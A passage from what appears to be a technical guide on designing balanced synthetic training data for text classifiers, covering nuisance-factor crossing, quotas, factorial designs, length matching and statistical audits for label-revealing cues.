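If language shifts the activations by 3 units and code by 1, the score is 8, and the probe labels Spanish prose as code. The feature with the larger shift determines the label, much as a scaled-up shortcut determines the classifier's output under the max-margin account. An instruction can help only by changing **a** or **b**. The researchers found that it hardly changed how the model represented the passage, but it did change the answer the model was about to give, which is what fine-tuning adjusts. Accordingly, a feature's effect on activations at the last token predicted its fine-tuning strength better (rank correlation 0.85) than its effect on the passage average did (0.63).

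The formula gives the same result when the correlation runs the other way, and for probes the direction almost never mattered. It sometimes mattered for fine-tuning, though the researchers could not find out why. When confident, happy texts were contrasted with hedged, sad ones, the fine-tuned model learned mood, but when confident, sad texts were contrasted with hedged, happy ones, it learned confidence.

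Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) had already found limits to instructions in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*. They put 16 ambiguous examples in the prompt of GPT-3 models, without training the models. Adding an instruction that named the intended feature raised an instruction-tuned model's agreement with that feature by 12 to 24 percentage points, but changed the base model's agreement by less than 3 points. Even the instruction-tuned model still sorted reviews by sentiment when told to use the final punctuation mark.

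### How far to trust the ranking

The researchers did much of this work with an automated system of language models, which ran experiments that a human had designed. They read the write-ups, used an automated reviewer and checked that the released code reproduced the main figures, but did not review the code in detail. They think it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong, but put the chance that the overall picture is right at about 80 per cent. They worry most about the generated passages, which they only spot-checked. The probe results seem the most reliable, because they recur across several models and agree with a simple calculation.

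In an ordinary training set, unlike in these contests, a target property competes with many factors at once, and few of them coincide with it perfectly. When the researchers let six features compete, probes and fine-tuning agreed less well. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), which measures availability mathematically, reports that a shortcut's availability rises with its correlation to the class, and that the measure can miss a second shortcut if the network learns another one first. A developer who balances the strongest factor should therefore recheck the others afterwards.

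With that caution, developers can use the ranking to prioritise factors that are stronger than the target property and likely to differ between the classes. The size of the gap in strength also indicates how thoroughly to balance them. The researchers added a third cell to the training data, for example English code labelled as code, and left the fourth out. This corrected the fourth cell in 69 per cent of pairs, but failed systematically once the nuisance feature was stronger by more than about 12.7. Most failures involved lying and similar behaviours, so filling every cell matters most for these targets. When the researchers added only a few counterexamples, the number of counterexamples mattered more than their share of the data.

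### Auditing a classifier with a designed experiment

Another way to find the important factors is to vary them deliberately and see which ones change a trained classifier's errors. *Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failures* (Sarkar, 2026) does this with generated images, using the methods that Fisher and Yates developed for field trials.

Five two-level factors have 32 combinations, and a *fractional factorial* plan tests a chosen subset of them. Sarkar's smallest plan has eight. The developer codes the levels of each factor as +1 and −1, runs all eight combinations of *A*, *B* and *C*, and sets *D* = *AB* and *E* = *AC*. Each level of each factor then occurs four times. However, as with a Latin square, some effects can't be separated, such as the effect of *D* and the joint effect of *A* and *B*. If *A* is language, *B* is length, and a classifier's errors depend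 on their combination, the audit will show this as an effect of whichever factor the developer assigned to *D*.

Sarkar mistakenly labels this plan of five factors in eight runs "Resolution IV", which would mean that no single-factor effect is mixed up with a two-factor effect. Minitab's *Available 2-level factorial designs* lists the plan as Resolution III, and *Tables of 2^(k-p) Fractional Factorial Designs* lists no clear effects for it. Sixteen runs would be enough to keep single-factor effects separate from two-factor effects.

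The next step is an *analysis of variance*, which divides the variation in the classifier's loss (its penalty for wrong or unsure predictions) among the factors. For each factor, Sarkar groups the losses by level and computes

*F* = (variance between levels) / (variance within levels)

with each variance adjusted for the number of groups or examples. An *F* well above 1 suggests that the factor affects the loss. If performance drops on levels that were rare or absent in training, Sarkar classifies the factor as a coverage gap, which calls for more varied examples. Otherwise, a nuisance factor with a statistically significant *F* counts as a spurious dependence, which calls for matched images that differ only in that factor.

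A made-up example shows what this can and can't detect. Suppose a classifier trained on short Spanish code and short English prose has these losses on eight new texts:

| | Short Spanish | Long Spanish | Short English | Long English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Prose | 1.8 | 2.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The mean loss is 1.2, and the squared deviations from it add up to 5.44. Short texts have an average loss of 1.0 and long ones 1.4, each 0.2 from the mean, so length accounts for 8 × 0.2² = 0.32 of that total. Its *F* is 0.32 / (5.12 / 6) ≈ 0.38. Spanish and English texts both have an average loss of 1.2, so language accounts for none of the total and its *F* is zero.

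Yet the classifier is clearly relying on language. Its losses average 0.4 on Spanish code and English prose, and 2.0 on English code and Spanish prose. Each average is 0.8 from the overall mean. Neither class nor language has an effect alone, so their interaction accounts for the full 8 × 0.8² = 5.12, or 94 per cent of the variation. At a given level of a factor, a shortcut lowers the loss for one class and raises it for the other, so it appears mainly in the interaction between class and factor. Missing coverage tends to raise the loss for both classes, as length does here. Sarkar examines one factor at a time but acknowledges that strong interactions may require a fuller analysis.

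This weakness shows in the first experiment, which used simple images of squares, ellipses and hearts. In the 30,000 training images, each shape had its own range of horizontal positions, and only 5 of 40 orientations occurred. The network classified all the training images correctly but only 49.9 per cent of a balanced test set. In the audit, orientation had an *F* of 45.9, horizontal position only 2.1, and scale, which had no planted bias, 5.8. All three were statistically significant, so the rule as written would have flagged scale as a spurious dependence too, perhaps only because small shapes are harder to recognise.

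Adding 3,000 images aimed at the two planted faults raised accuracy to 79.0 per cent. Adding the same number drawn at random from a balanced pool raised it to 82.4 per cent, and a variant of random sampling reached 85.1 per cent. The audit also used more images than the repair, because Sarkar ran it on 5,000 balanced images instead of the eight-run plan. A developer whose generator can easily vary every factor may do better to train on balanced data from the start, and save the audit for cases where varying every factor is impractical.

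In the second experiment, a network had to outline objects in computer-drawn scenes. Background complexity had the largest *F*, 89.8. Sarkar calls it a shortcut, but every training scene had a plain background, so the background could not have indicated any class. A more natural explanation is that the training data lacked complex backgrounds. The overlap between predicted and true outlines rose from 0.948 to 0.9995 with a hundred targeted scenes and to 1.000 with a hundred random ones.

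Sarkar also tried penalising the network for representing matched images differently. The penalty did slightly worse than training on the targeted scenes alone, and the *F* for camera angle rose from 2.2 to 134.5. Sarkar suggests that the network shifted its reliance to other factors. Since *F* is a ratio and hardly any error remained, the actual change in loss may have been tiny.

A third experiment used the audit to check the generator. When Sarkar made the drawing style also change an object's size, the *F* for style rose from 2.4 to 7.1 and the *F* for size fell from 11.4 to 3.6. A developer could use the audit this way to detect when changing one factor also changes another.

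### Nuisance or evidence

Both methods start from a list that someone has already divided into the target property and nuisance factors. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, reviewed 287 papers to see how researchers justify that division. Only 12 used the statistical definition, under which a correlation is spurious if it isn't causal. In the others, researchers called correlations spurious because they fail on new data (126 papers), are irrelevant to the task (104), cause harm (80) or play no part in how a human would do the task (53). Some papers gave several reasons. Bell and Wang conclude that whether a correlation is spurious usually depends on what the developer wants, and rarely on the data alone.

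These reasons can conflict, as they do in detecting toxic comments. Minority groups receive a disproportionate amount of online abuse, so a mention of one is real and fairly stable evidence that a comment is abusive. If 30 per cent of comments mentioning a group are abusive, against 10 per cent of other comments, the mention alone nearly quadruples the odds of abuse. A moderator who wants to catch as much abuse as possible for a given number of removals has a reason to let the classifier use the mention.

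The harm falls on people who mention the group innocently, often its own members. Bell and Wang cite work in which toxicity detectors rated neutral words such as "gay" and "lesbian" as highly toxic. A developer who gives this harm more weight will treat the mention as a nuisance factor and generate equal numbers of abusive and harmless comments about each group. The classifier then can't use the base rate to classify ambiguous comments, and will probably miss some abuse it would otherwise have caught. The developer must not balance whether a comment attacks the group, because that is part of what makes it toxic.

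## Crossing classes with factors and generating the examples

Suppose a developer wants a classifier that tells scam messages from genuine ones, and has settled on five nuisance factors: six topics, four formats, three lengths, four language models as writers, and two languages. Building the set is then mostly bookkeeping:

1. Form every cell, taking one level from each factor.
2. Strike out any cell that the generator could not fill believably for one of the classes, and strike it out for every class.
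3. Give every class the same quota in each remaining cell.
4. Generate the examples, using prompts that differ only in the class and levels they specify.
5. Check the label and levels of each example.
6. Replace each rejected example with a new one of the same class in the same cell. If a class still falls short after a fixed number of attempts, lower the quota in that cell for every class.

The five factors give 6 × 4 × 3 × 4 × 2 = 576 cells. With five scams and five genuine messages in each, the set has 5,760 messages. So few per cell are enough because the classifier learns from all the cells together, which gives it 2,880 examples of each class. One example of each class per cell, or 1,152 messages in total, would make the cell uninformative about the class, and the rest add variety. Yu, Zhuang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Model as Attributed Training Data Generator*, paid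 about a dollar per thousand short texts from ChatGPT. At that price, the whole set would cost five or six dollars to generate.

Suppose one of the formats is a phone text message and the longest length is 500 words. Hardly anyone sends a genuine text message that long, so the developer drops this combination from both classes. This removes 6 × 4 × 2 = 48 cells and leaves 5,280 messages. If the developer dropped it only from the genuine class, because a scammer might write a text that long, the 240 remaining long text messages would all be scams.

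Sometimes a cell is impossible because the supposed nuisance factor is part of what defines the class. *Narrow Decision Models* (Antunes, Schmith and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier that routes court communications within a public legal office and identifies those that don't concern the institution. A communication that names the institution as a party to a lawsuit concerns it by definition, whatever the subject. If a developer changed only the subject and labelled the result "does not concern us", the label would contradict that definition. Party status is evidence of the class, so the developer should leave it out of the crossing.

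### Exact quotas and random draws

Drawing the class and factor levels of each example at random is simpler, but it balances the set only on average. If each class has a probability of one half, the share of scams in a group of *n* messages has a standard deviation of √(0.25/*n*), which is 5 percentage points for a group of 100.

If the developer tossed a coin for the class of each message, large groups would still be nearly balanced. Among 2,880 English messages, the standard deviation of each class's share would be about 0.9 percentage points, so a rule based on language alone would gain almost nothing. But only about a quarter of the ten-message cells would split evenly, and on average one of the 576 would contain a single class. A classifier that learned the majority class of every cell would be right about 62 per cent of the time on the training set, against 50 per cent with exact quotas.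 Because it would have to learn hundreds of separate facts, it is less likely to learn this shortcut than "Spanish means scam", but quotas remove it with almost no extra work.

Generation tools often use random draws because their purpose is variety. In *Mitigating Prompt Sensitivity*, Nathawani describes how NVIDIA produces many phrasings of the instructions that accompany exam questions, so that a language model's accuracy depends less on the wording. Six samplers choose attributes such as tone, strictness and verbosity. NVIDIA generates about 1,000 records from the 3,240 possible combinations. If the draws are uniform and independent, those records include about 860 different combinations, just over a quarter of the total. Such gaps are acceptable when there are no classes to balance. For a classifier, the developer could draw combinations in the same way and then write one example of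 every class for each, which would keep the factors exactly balanced across classes.

### Replacing rejected examples

Some generated examples will be unusable. In Nathawani's pipeline, a language model applied three yes-or-no checks to the examples, and a filter removed the 15 to 20 per cent that failed at least one. Deleting failures preserves the balance only if each class loses the same number of examples in every cell, which is unlikely when one class is harder to write than another.

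Suppose one of the four writer models refuses half of the requests for scams. It supplies 360 scams instead of 720, along with its 720 genuine messages, so two thirds of its output is genuine. To make up the shortfall, the developer asks the other three models for 120 extra scams each. Both classes again have 2,880 messages, but each of those three models has now written 840 scams and 720 genuine messages. A rule that labels the first model's messages as genuine and all others as scams is right 56 per cent of the time, even though the class totals are equal. The developer should instead retry the first model, perhaps with a different prompt for both classes, or reduce its quota of genuine messages to match its scams.

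Relabelling causes a similar problem. If the checker judges a message requested as a scam to be genuine, moving it to the genuine class turns a five-to-five cell into a four-to-six one. It is better to discard the message and request another scam.

Replacing rejected examples with others from the same cell preserves the counts, but the content can still become skewed. A writer model that refuses the most harmful requests may fill its quota with mild scams, so its scams will differ from those of other models. A checker that recognises scams mainly by their urgent tone will reject the calm ones, so tone will correlate with class in every cell. Recording the rejection rate for each class and cell can give early warning of both problems. A separate model should check the label without seeing which class the prompt specified, while an ordinary program can count words and identify the language.

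Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, went further and balanced sources, length bands and writers through the sampling plan alone, without removing any examples. Their dataset, which tests detectors of AI-written text, starts from 600 human texts from each of three collections (news, stories and web pages), with 200 in each of three length bands. For every human text, each of four language models wrote a new text on the same topic, rewrote the human text, and rewrote its own new text. They allowed up to three retries per request and completed all 7,200 combinations of human text and model.

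Automated checks found faults in 145 of the 21,600 generated texts (0.67 per cent). Most were under 50 words, and a few were refusals. Perrone and Romano left them in, which kept their counts exact. In a training set, replacing them with texts from the same writer and source would be better still.

### Writing every class in fewer cells

Two more factors with four levels each would increase the number of cells from 576 to 9,216. The easiest way to limit this number is to use only some of the cells but write examples of every class in each one. The class remains exactly independent of all the factors together, because the independence proof requires constant class shares only in the cells used.

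The developer can choose the cells systematically. Number the topics 0 to 5, the formats 0 to 3, the languages 0 and 1, and the writers 0 to 3. For each combination of topic, format, length and language, use only the writer whose number is the remainder after dividing

topic + format + 2 × language

by 4. This leaves 144 of the 576 cells. For any two factors, all pairs of levels still occur equally often, so every writer produces every format, every topic appears in both languages, and so on. Five examples of each class per cell now require 1,440 messages, a quarter of the full set. Alternatively, the developer could keep the original budget and write 20 examples of each class in each cell.

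This loses some coverage, since each writer produces only some combinations of topic, format and language. Yu and colleagues tested a much greater loss of coverage. They generated 50 texts per class with one attribute fixed, such as using the same writing style throughout, and left the others random. An attribute with the same level for every class cannot reveal the class, so any harm must come from the missing variety. Most of these restricted sets produced worse classifiers than sets with fully random attributes. Fixing every attribute at the level that had worked best on its own was clearly worse too. The 144-cell plan keeps every level and every pair of levels, so its loss should be much smaller.

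### Treating the class as another column

Statisticians reduce the number of examples more drastically by writing only one class in each cell. An *orthogonal array* is a table with a row for each example and a column for each factor. It has *strength* *t* if, in any *t* of its columns, every combination of levels occurs equally often. If one column is the class, each class occurs equally often with every combination of levels of any *t* − 1 nuisance factors. A rule that predicts the class from *t* − 1 nuisance factors therefore can't do better than chance, but a rule that uses *t* or more may.

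The smallest useful case appears in lecture slides by Rocke (2025), in *Fractional Factorial Designs*. Three two-level factors have eight combinations. The slides' *half fraction* uses four of them, by coding the levels as −1 and +1 and setting the third column to the product of the first two. With the class as the third column, it looks like this:

| Language | Length | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish (−1) | Short (−1) | Scam (+1) |
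| English (+1) | Short (−1) | Genuine (−1) |
| Spanish (−1) | Long (+1) | Genuine (−1) |
| English (+1) | Long (+1) | Scam (+1) |

Any two columns contain each of the four combinations once, so the array has strength 2. This is the earlier case of marginal balance, in which language and length together determine the class, and they would still do so if the four rows were copied a thousand times.

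The plan makes sense for an engineer. As Rocke explains, if any one of the three factors has no effect, the four runs contain every combination of the other two. Engineers also often assume that joint effects of several factors are small, though in one of Rocke's examples a roller bearing lasted between 16 and 26 hours with at most one of two design changes, but 85 or 128 hours with both. The engineer's assumption is a guess about nature and may be right, whereas in a training set the product rule holds in every row because the developer assigned the classes that way.

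Arrays of greater strength make the rule more complicated without removing it. Take four two-level nuisance factors, *A* to *D*, and enough money for 16 examples, or some multiple of 16. Here are two ways to spend it:

| Plan | Cells used | Classes in each cell | Smallest set of factors that reveals the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose cells with *D* = *ABC* and write both classes in each | 8 of 16 | 2 | None |
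| Use every cell and set the class to *ABCD* | 16 of 16 | 1 | All four together |

Setting the class to *ABCD* gives better coverage, but a network could still predict the class from the factors by learning their four-way product or memorising the 16 cells. That is harder than learning a product of two factors, so this plan may be tolerable when coverage matters a great deal. However, with only a few factors and many examples per cell, a large network has ample capacity to memorise the cells, so writing both classes in half the cells is safer.

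A developer can repair a set that has only one class in each cell by adding the missing class to each cell. NIST describes this remedy for an eight-run experiment in which the fourth factor, here the class, equals the product of the other three. The experimenter runs the "other half", eight more rows in which the fourth factor has the opposite sign, completing the full sixteen-run design. Making the class a column saves money only by leaving out the examples that counterbalancing would add.

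### What networks learn from a partly filled table

Sometimes a class occurs with only some levels of a nuisance factor, because the other combinations are expensive or nobody thought of them. A network might still learn from the combinations it has that the factor doesn't matter. *DiagViB-6* (Eulig, Saranrittichai and colleagues, 2021) tested this with images of a single handwritten digit whose shape, size, position, hue, lightness and texture could be set independently. In each test, a network had to identify one of these properties while another served as the nuisance factor. Each of the two had three levels, which made nine combinations.

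When the training images filled only three of the nine boxes, so that each size had its own hue, a standard image network (ResNet18) identified the size correctly in 1 per cent of images with new combinations. Guessing would have scored 33 per cent, so the network was clearly relying on hue. Filling a fourth, fifth and sixth box raised accuracy on the combinations still missing from training to 19, 42 and 53 per cent. With all nine boxes filled, accuracy was at least 99 per cent. Filling more boxes helped less for some other pairs of properties. With six boxes filled, the network still used position to identify shape, and hue to identify texture.

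Adding a small number of examples to the empty boxes helped much more. When 5 per cent of the training images broke the link between shape and hue, accuracy at identifying shape in those rare combinations rose from 0 to 98 per cent. The network had seen these combinations in training, so this figure isn't directly comparable with those for unseen combinations. But a developer can decide which boxes to leave empty, and the result suggests that a small quota in every box is better than a large quota in some and none in the rest.

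Eulig and colleagues also tested whether what a network learns about one class transfers to another. In one version, the digits 3 and 4 each appeared equally often in red and green, while the digit 2 was always blue. Although hue did not distinguish 3 from 4, the network did barely better on red and green 2s than one trained with a different hue for each digit. Across nine models and six target properties, average gains were mostly within a few percentage points of zero. Only lightness improved substantially, and its results varied widely. Varying a factor within some classes therefore does not remove the need to vary it within the others.

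These networks were small by current standards, and all but one were trained from scratch. The 2026 contests between text features used a pretrained language model and had more encouraging results, except for the weakest targets, such as lying.

### Prompts with a slot for each factor

The obvious way to fill a cell is to write its levels into the prompt. For the scam classifier, a template might read:

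> Write a {length} {format} in {language} about {topic}. The message should be {class description}.

A program fills the slots from the table of cells and sends the prompt to the writer the table specifies. Everything outside the last slot stays the same for both classes.

Yu and colleagues popularised this kind of prompt for making training sets. For their baseline, they asked ChatGPT only for a news article on a given topic. A classifier trained to recognise locations labelled 68 per cent of the resulting articles as set in North America and 0.7 per cent as set in Africa. The skew also varied by class in ways that would have been hard to foresee. Real articles about tennis were set in North America far more often than in Oceania, but the generated ones showed the opposite pattern. A developer who leaves a factor out of the prompt therefore gets the generator's default for each class, and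 those defaults can differ between classes.

Their improved prompt added a subtopic, a range of lengths, a writing style and a location. ChatGPT suggested attributes and values, and the researchers selected among them. On four tasks with 23 to 50 classes each, classifiers trained on the resulting texts were 6 to 10 percentage points more accurate on real test data than those trained on texts from the simple prompt. Classifiers trained on real data were still more accurate, by 2.5 points for news and almost 19 for StackExchange questions.

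The richer prompts made the texts more varied as well as more evenly distributed, so the gain does not measure the effect of balancing alone. The program also drew the attribute values at random instead of meeting quotas. Variety probably accounts for a good part of the gain, given that the classifiers performed much worse when a single attribute was fixed.

Some of Yu and colleagues' attributes had a separate list of values for each class. "Defense spending", for instance, was a subtopic only of the federal budget. This is reasonable when topic is the target property, because the subtopic is part of what the classifier should recognise. They also removed subtopics that fitted a neighbouring class, such as the effect of trade tariffs on manufacturers, which could belong to "economy" or "international business". Separate lists would be a mistake for a nuisance factor. If the developer brainstorms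 one list of situations for scams and another for genuine messages, the classifier can learn which situations go with which class. Both classes should draw on a single list, so that each includes parcels, overdue bills and job offers.

A prompt can also control vocabulary. *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models (2026)* used a template with slots for a grammatical construction, a genre, a sub-genre and a set of required words. The prompt also prohibited any mention of grammar or explanation of the construction. The paper used this method to produce training text for a small language model, but both techniques also suit a classifier's training data. Requiring the same words in a scam and a genuine message stops those words from identifying the class. Prohibiting comments on the target property excludes scam examples that warn the reader about scams.

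### Pairs, rewrites and labels set in advance

Writing the two classes independently leaves many differences between them that are not on the list of factors. Matched pairs reduce these differences. For the scam classifier, a generator might take an invoice that links to a fake payment page and replace the link with instructions to pay through the usual account.

However, one member of each pair is then an original and the other a rewrite, and rewriting introduces differences of its own. Perrone and Romano instructed their models to keep rewrites at about the same length, but the average fell from 297 words to 227 for human texts and from 237 to 210 for model-written texts. If every genuine message is a rewritten scam, the trained model may learn to treat shorter, smoother messages as genuine. The developer can prevent this by starting half the pairs in each cell from a scam and half from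 a genuine message. This counterbalances the order of writing, as psychologists traditionally counterbalance the order of treatments.

Rewriting can also change the nuisance factor while keeping the class the same. For both classes, a generator turns each message into an email, a letter and a chat, or translates it. The same content then appears at every level of the factor, which is close to the ideal case for a max-margin classifier. Researchers have used such format rewrites with probes for whether a language model recognises that it is being tested. All versions of a message must go on the same side of the train-test split, because a classifier could otherwise score well by remembering the content.

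Perrone and Romano's results suggest that rewriting both classes with one model does not erase the differences in where they came from. They set each detector to flag 1 per cent of the original human texts. At that setting, the two best detectors flagged 78 and 83 per cent of model-written texts that the same model had rewritten, but only 31 and 15 per cent of rewritten human texts. The rewriting instructions were closely parallel, but Perrone and Romano caution that the models may have altered the two kinds of text to different degrees, so the gap does not measure the effect of origin alone. Either way, a set in which humans wrote one class and a model wrote the other would remain risky after both had been rewritten.

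When definite facts determine the target property, a program can set the label before any text exists. Antunes and colleagues do this for their court communications. The program first draws a specification that includes the responsible unit, the legal matter, the type of act, the deadline, and whether there is an injunction or a penalty. Fixed rules then compute the label for every question the classifier must answer. For urgency, an injunction against the institution means at least level 3, and a deadline in hours means level 4. The program assembles the text last, from prepared openings, bodies, closings and phrases that express the specified facts.

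This arrangement suits quotas because the developer can balance the table of specifications before generating any text. It also removes the need to ask a model for the label. The text may still not express the specification, and if a body reads like a different type of act, every communication that uses it will have the wrong label. Antunes and colleagues train a classifier to look for such bodies, and they rewrite those it misclassifies. They also divide the phrases among training, validation, selection and test sets so that no phrase or paraphrase of it appears in more than one, and they test the texts for surface clues to the label.

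### Matching lengths

Length needs special care because almost any classifier can detect it and generators follow instructions about it only loosely. *When Benchmarks Mislead (2026)* examines a fake-news dataset in which fake articles average 117 words and real ones 35. A classifier trained on this dataset labelled almost every article in another collection as fake. Articles in that collection average 160 to 170 words in both classes, so the paper infers that the classifier had learned to treat long articles as fake. That is the most likely explanation for such lopsided predictions, although the two collections may differ in other ways.

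*LLMTrace (2025)*, a collection of human and AI-written texts, balances the lengths of the human texts and then includes a target length in each generation prompt, so that the AI texts follow the same distribution. Each AI text also shares its theme with a human one. A developer should still measure the results, because models can miss the target length. In Perrone and Romano's dataset, the direct-generation prompts specified the length band of the corresponding human text, but the output was 60 words shorter on average.

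The usual correction is to compare histograms. The developer sorts the finished texts of each class into narrow bins by length and makes the counts agree in every bin. Suppose one cell of a larger set contains these messages:

| | 50–99 words | 100–149 words | 150–199 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scam | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| Genuine | 25 | 25 | 10 |

Keeping the smaller count in each bin leaves 10 short, 25 medium and 10 long messages in each class, and discards 15 scams and 15 genuine messages. If the budget allows, it is better to generate another 15 short scams, 5 medium genuine messages and 10 long genuine messages, which would bring both classes to 25 short, 30 medium and 20 long. The developer must balance the counts separately in each cell, since adding short scams in English to make up for missing ones in Spanish would create a new link between language, length and class.

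The bins must also be narrow. Perrone and Romano's longest band runs from 351 to 500 words, so two classes could have equal counts in that band even if one averaged 370 words and the other 480. A cell with five examples of each class has too few for a histogram, so it is easier to match them one by one. If a scam has 83 words, the developer requests genuine messages of 83 words for the same cell and accepts the first within a few words of that length.

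## Testing a finished set for cues that still reveal the class

When every quota is met, each cell of the scam set holds five scams and five genuine messages. But the quotas balance only what the prompts specified, and the generator determines everything else. If the writer models open most scams with "We noticed unusual activity" and most genuine messages with "Just a quick reminder", the opening reveals the class in every cell, and the table of counts doesn't show it.

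*Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (Proebsting and Poliak, 2025) reports cues like this in data with an almost ideal design. GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B recreated part of a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another. For each image caption, the models wrote one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false, so every caption occurred once with each class. Proebsting and Poliak then trained classifiers on the new sentences without the captions. Judging whether a sentence follows from a caption requires seeing the caption, so accuracy should have been about 33 per cent. BERT, a small language model from 2018, reached 86 to 96 per cent, compared with 72 per cent on sentences that crowd workers had written from the same instructions.

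The models had reused stock phrases. Given a caption about two women hiking, GPT-4 wrote the false sentence "Two women are swimming in a pool". The phrase "swimming in a pool" occurs more than 10,000 times in the GPT-4 training set, which has about 44,500 false sentences. Using several models to write the sentences would not have removed the problem, because classifiers trained on one model's sentences also did well on the other models'.

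Newer generators can leave similar cues. For *Substrate Asymmetry in User-Side Memory*, Deng (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write questions about invented people, some about facts in the person's history and some about facts missing from it. A small classifier that saw only the questions told the two kinds apart about 89 per cent of the time. Deng's examples suggest that it could rely on phrasing, since "What city does this person currently live in?" presupposes an answer and "Has this person ever mentioned a peanut allergy?" does not.

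### Text first or label first

A model that doesn't know the class can't tailor its wording to it, so Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of generating labelled text in *On Causal and Anticausal LLM-based Data Synthesis*. In the "causal" order, the model writes a text and a label is added afterwards, as happens with most real data. In the "anticausal" order, which most generation methods use, the prompt names the label and the model writes a text to fit. They used GPT-5 to build training sets for three tasks, fine-tuned BERT and a one-billion-parameter Llama model on them, and tested the fine-tuned models on human-curated benchmarks.

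Label-first data caused the larger drop in accuracy on every task and with both models. The declines ranged from 13.7 to 59.1 per cent for BERT and 4.9 to 54.3 per cent for Llama. The label-first texts also differed more from human ones. This fits the suspicion that naming the class adds cues to the text, but the comparison does not isolate them. A model that writes without a label may also produce more varied texts or more borderline cases, and either could help the classifier.

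Writing text first makes counterbalancing harder. A model asked for ordinary messages will write few scams, so the developer might need hundreds of attempts to find five scams for one cell. The labels may also be wrong. *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk* (2025) reports that classifiers trained on a language model's labels had lower and less stable performance than those trained on gold labels. There is also a theoretical problem, since Schrouff and colleagues found that balancing usually fails when the text causes the label.

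*Data Generation Using Large Language Models for Text Classification* (2024) recommends naming the label so that the developer controls class shares, but notes that words such as "only" in the generated questions hinted at the answer "false". Having a model rephrase the questions without seeing the answer improved performance. For the scam set, a second model could rewrite every message in both classes without being given its class. That would remove some telltale wording, but a stock situation or an urgent tone could remain, so the developer still has to test the result.

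### A deliberately weak classifier

The usual test is to see whether a classifier can predict the class from features that should be unrelated to it, such as word count, punctuation or the first word. The classifier must not have access to the target property, because a strong model given the whole message could separate scams from genuine messages with or without a shortcut, and a high score would show little.

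Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, used six such features to audit TruthfulQA, a benchmark that pairs a correct and an incorrect answer to each of 790 questions. The features were the number of negations, whether the answer opens with one, the rate of hedging words, the word count, the average word length and the share of distinct words. A logistic regression using only these features, and not the questions, labelled 68.9 per cent of the answers correctly, with an AUROC of 0.715. Removing the two negation features lowered the AUROC to 0.592.

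Negation is partly a legitimate cue here, because the questions concern common misconceptions and the right answer to a misconception is often a denial. Namjoo and colleagues accept this but argue that labels in a general test of truthfulness should not be so predictable from negation. Another benchmark, HaluEval QA, is more clearly flawed, since its hallucinated answers average 11.2 words and its accurate ones 2.3. The six features give an AUROC of 0.973 on it. A later benchmark has the same problem because 10,000 of its 14,900 test examples were copied from HaluEval QA.

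Most audits don't give an obvious result, so the developer has to decide whether the classifier's score could be luck. Suppose a classifier trained on surface features gets 56 per cent right on 1,000 held-out messages, half of them scams. Guessing would get 500 right on average, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 15.8. The classifier got 560, which is 60 / 15.8 ≈ 3.8 standard deviations above chance. Guessing would do that well less than once in 10,000 attempts, so the set almost certainly contains a cue.

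With only 100 held-out messages, an accuracy of 56 per cent would be 1.2 standard deviations above chance and could easily be luck. With 100,000 messages, 50.5 per cent would be 3.2 standard deviations above chance, but a cue that weak would rarely matter. The developer therefore needs to consider the size of the effect as well as its statistical significance.

The formula assumes a fixed classifier and independent test items. It can give misleading results when the developer uses cross-validation, which divides the data into parts, or folds, and tests on each after training on the rest. Görgen, Hebart and colleagues (2017) point out in *The Same Analysis Approach* that accuracies from cross-validation do not follow the binomial distribution behind the formula.

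A *permutation null* avoids that assumption. The developer shuffles the class labels, repeats the whole procedure, including the training, and records the accuracy. Suppose that 3 of 999 shuffles give an accuracy at least as high as the real one. The estimated probability of such a result by chance is then (3 + 1) / (999 + 1) = 0.004. The developer should shuffle labels within cells or matched pairs, so that the shuffled sets are balanced in the same way as the real one.

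### Planting a cue

An audit that finds nothing may be too weak. To check, the developer can add a known cue to a copy of the set, for instance by inserting "kindly" into 10 per cent of the scams and none of the genuine messages. A rule that labels a message a scam only if it contains "kindly" gets every genuine message and a tenth of the scams right, so its accuracy is 55 per cent. On 1,000 held-out messages, that is 3.2 standard deviations above chance. If the audit doesn't detect the cue, the features or the sample is inadequate.

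If "kindly" appeared in only 2 per cent of the scams, the same rule would be right 51 per cent of the time, or 0.6 standard deviations above chance. Planting rarer and rarer cues shows roughly how weak a cue the audit can detect.

Some cues are strong in only part of the set, so an audit of the whole set can miss them. If one of the four writer models reveals the class in every message and the others never do, a classifier that uses this cue is right only 62.5 per cent of the time overall. A cue that points to scams in English and to genuine messages in Spanish may not help a linear classifier. The developer should therefore repeat the audit separately for each writer, language and format, and correct for the extra tests, because at a 5 per cent threshold twenty independent audits of a clean set would produce one false alarm on average.

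### Repairing the set

The developer can look for the cue among the features with the largest weights, then rewrite or replace the affected messages, or remove the cue, and run the audit again. McKenzie and colleagues used a bag-of-words filter, based on word counts, on their high-stakes data. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) removed answers that had leaked into rewritten prompts.

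Namjoo and colleagues repaired TruthfulQA by deleting whole pairs, which keeps the classes equal. They gave each pair the score

*b* = Σ |β_f| × |Δ_f|

where β_f is the audit classifier's weight on feature *f*, and Δ_f is the difference between the pair's two answers on that feature, in standard deviations. The sum includes only features on which the pair differs in the same direction as the dataset as a whole. A correct answer with many more negations than its incorrect partner therefore gets a high score. The program deletes the highest-scoring pair, retrains the classifier and continues until the AUROC falls to a chosen limit. It then restores any deleted pairs that it can without exceeding the limit.

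This left 476 of the 790 pairs, with an AUROC of 0.528. A developer with a generator can write replacements instead of losing 40 per cent of the data, though the labels of the new texts need checking. The final AUROC also makes the repair look better than it is, because the program used the same six features to decide what to delete. A fairer check would use features that were not used in the repair.

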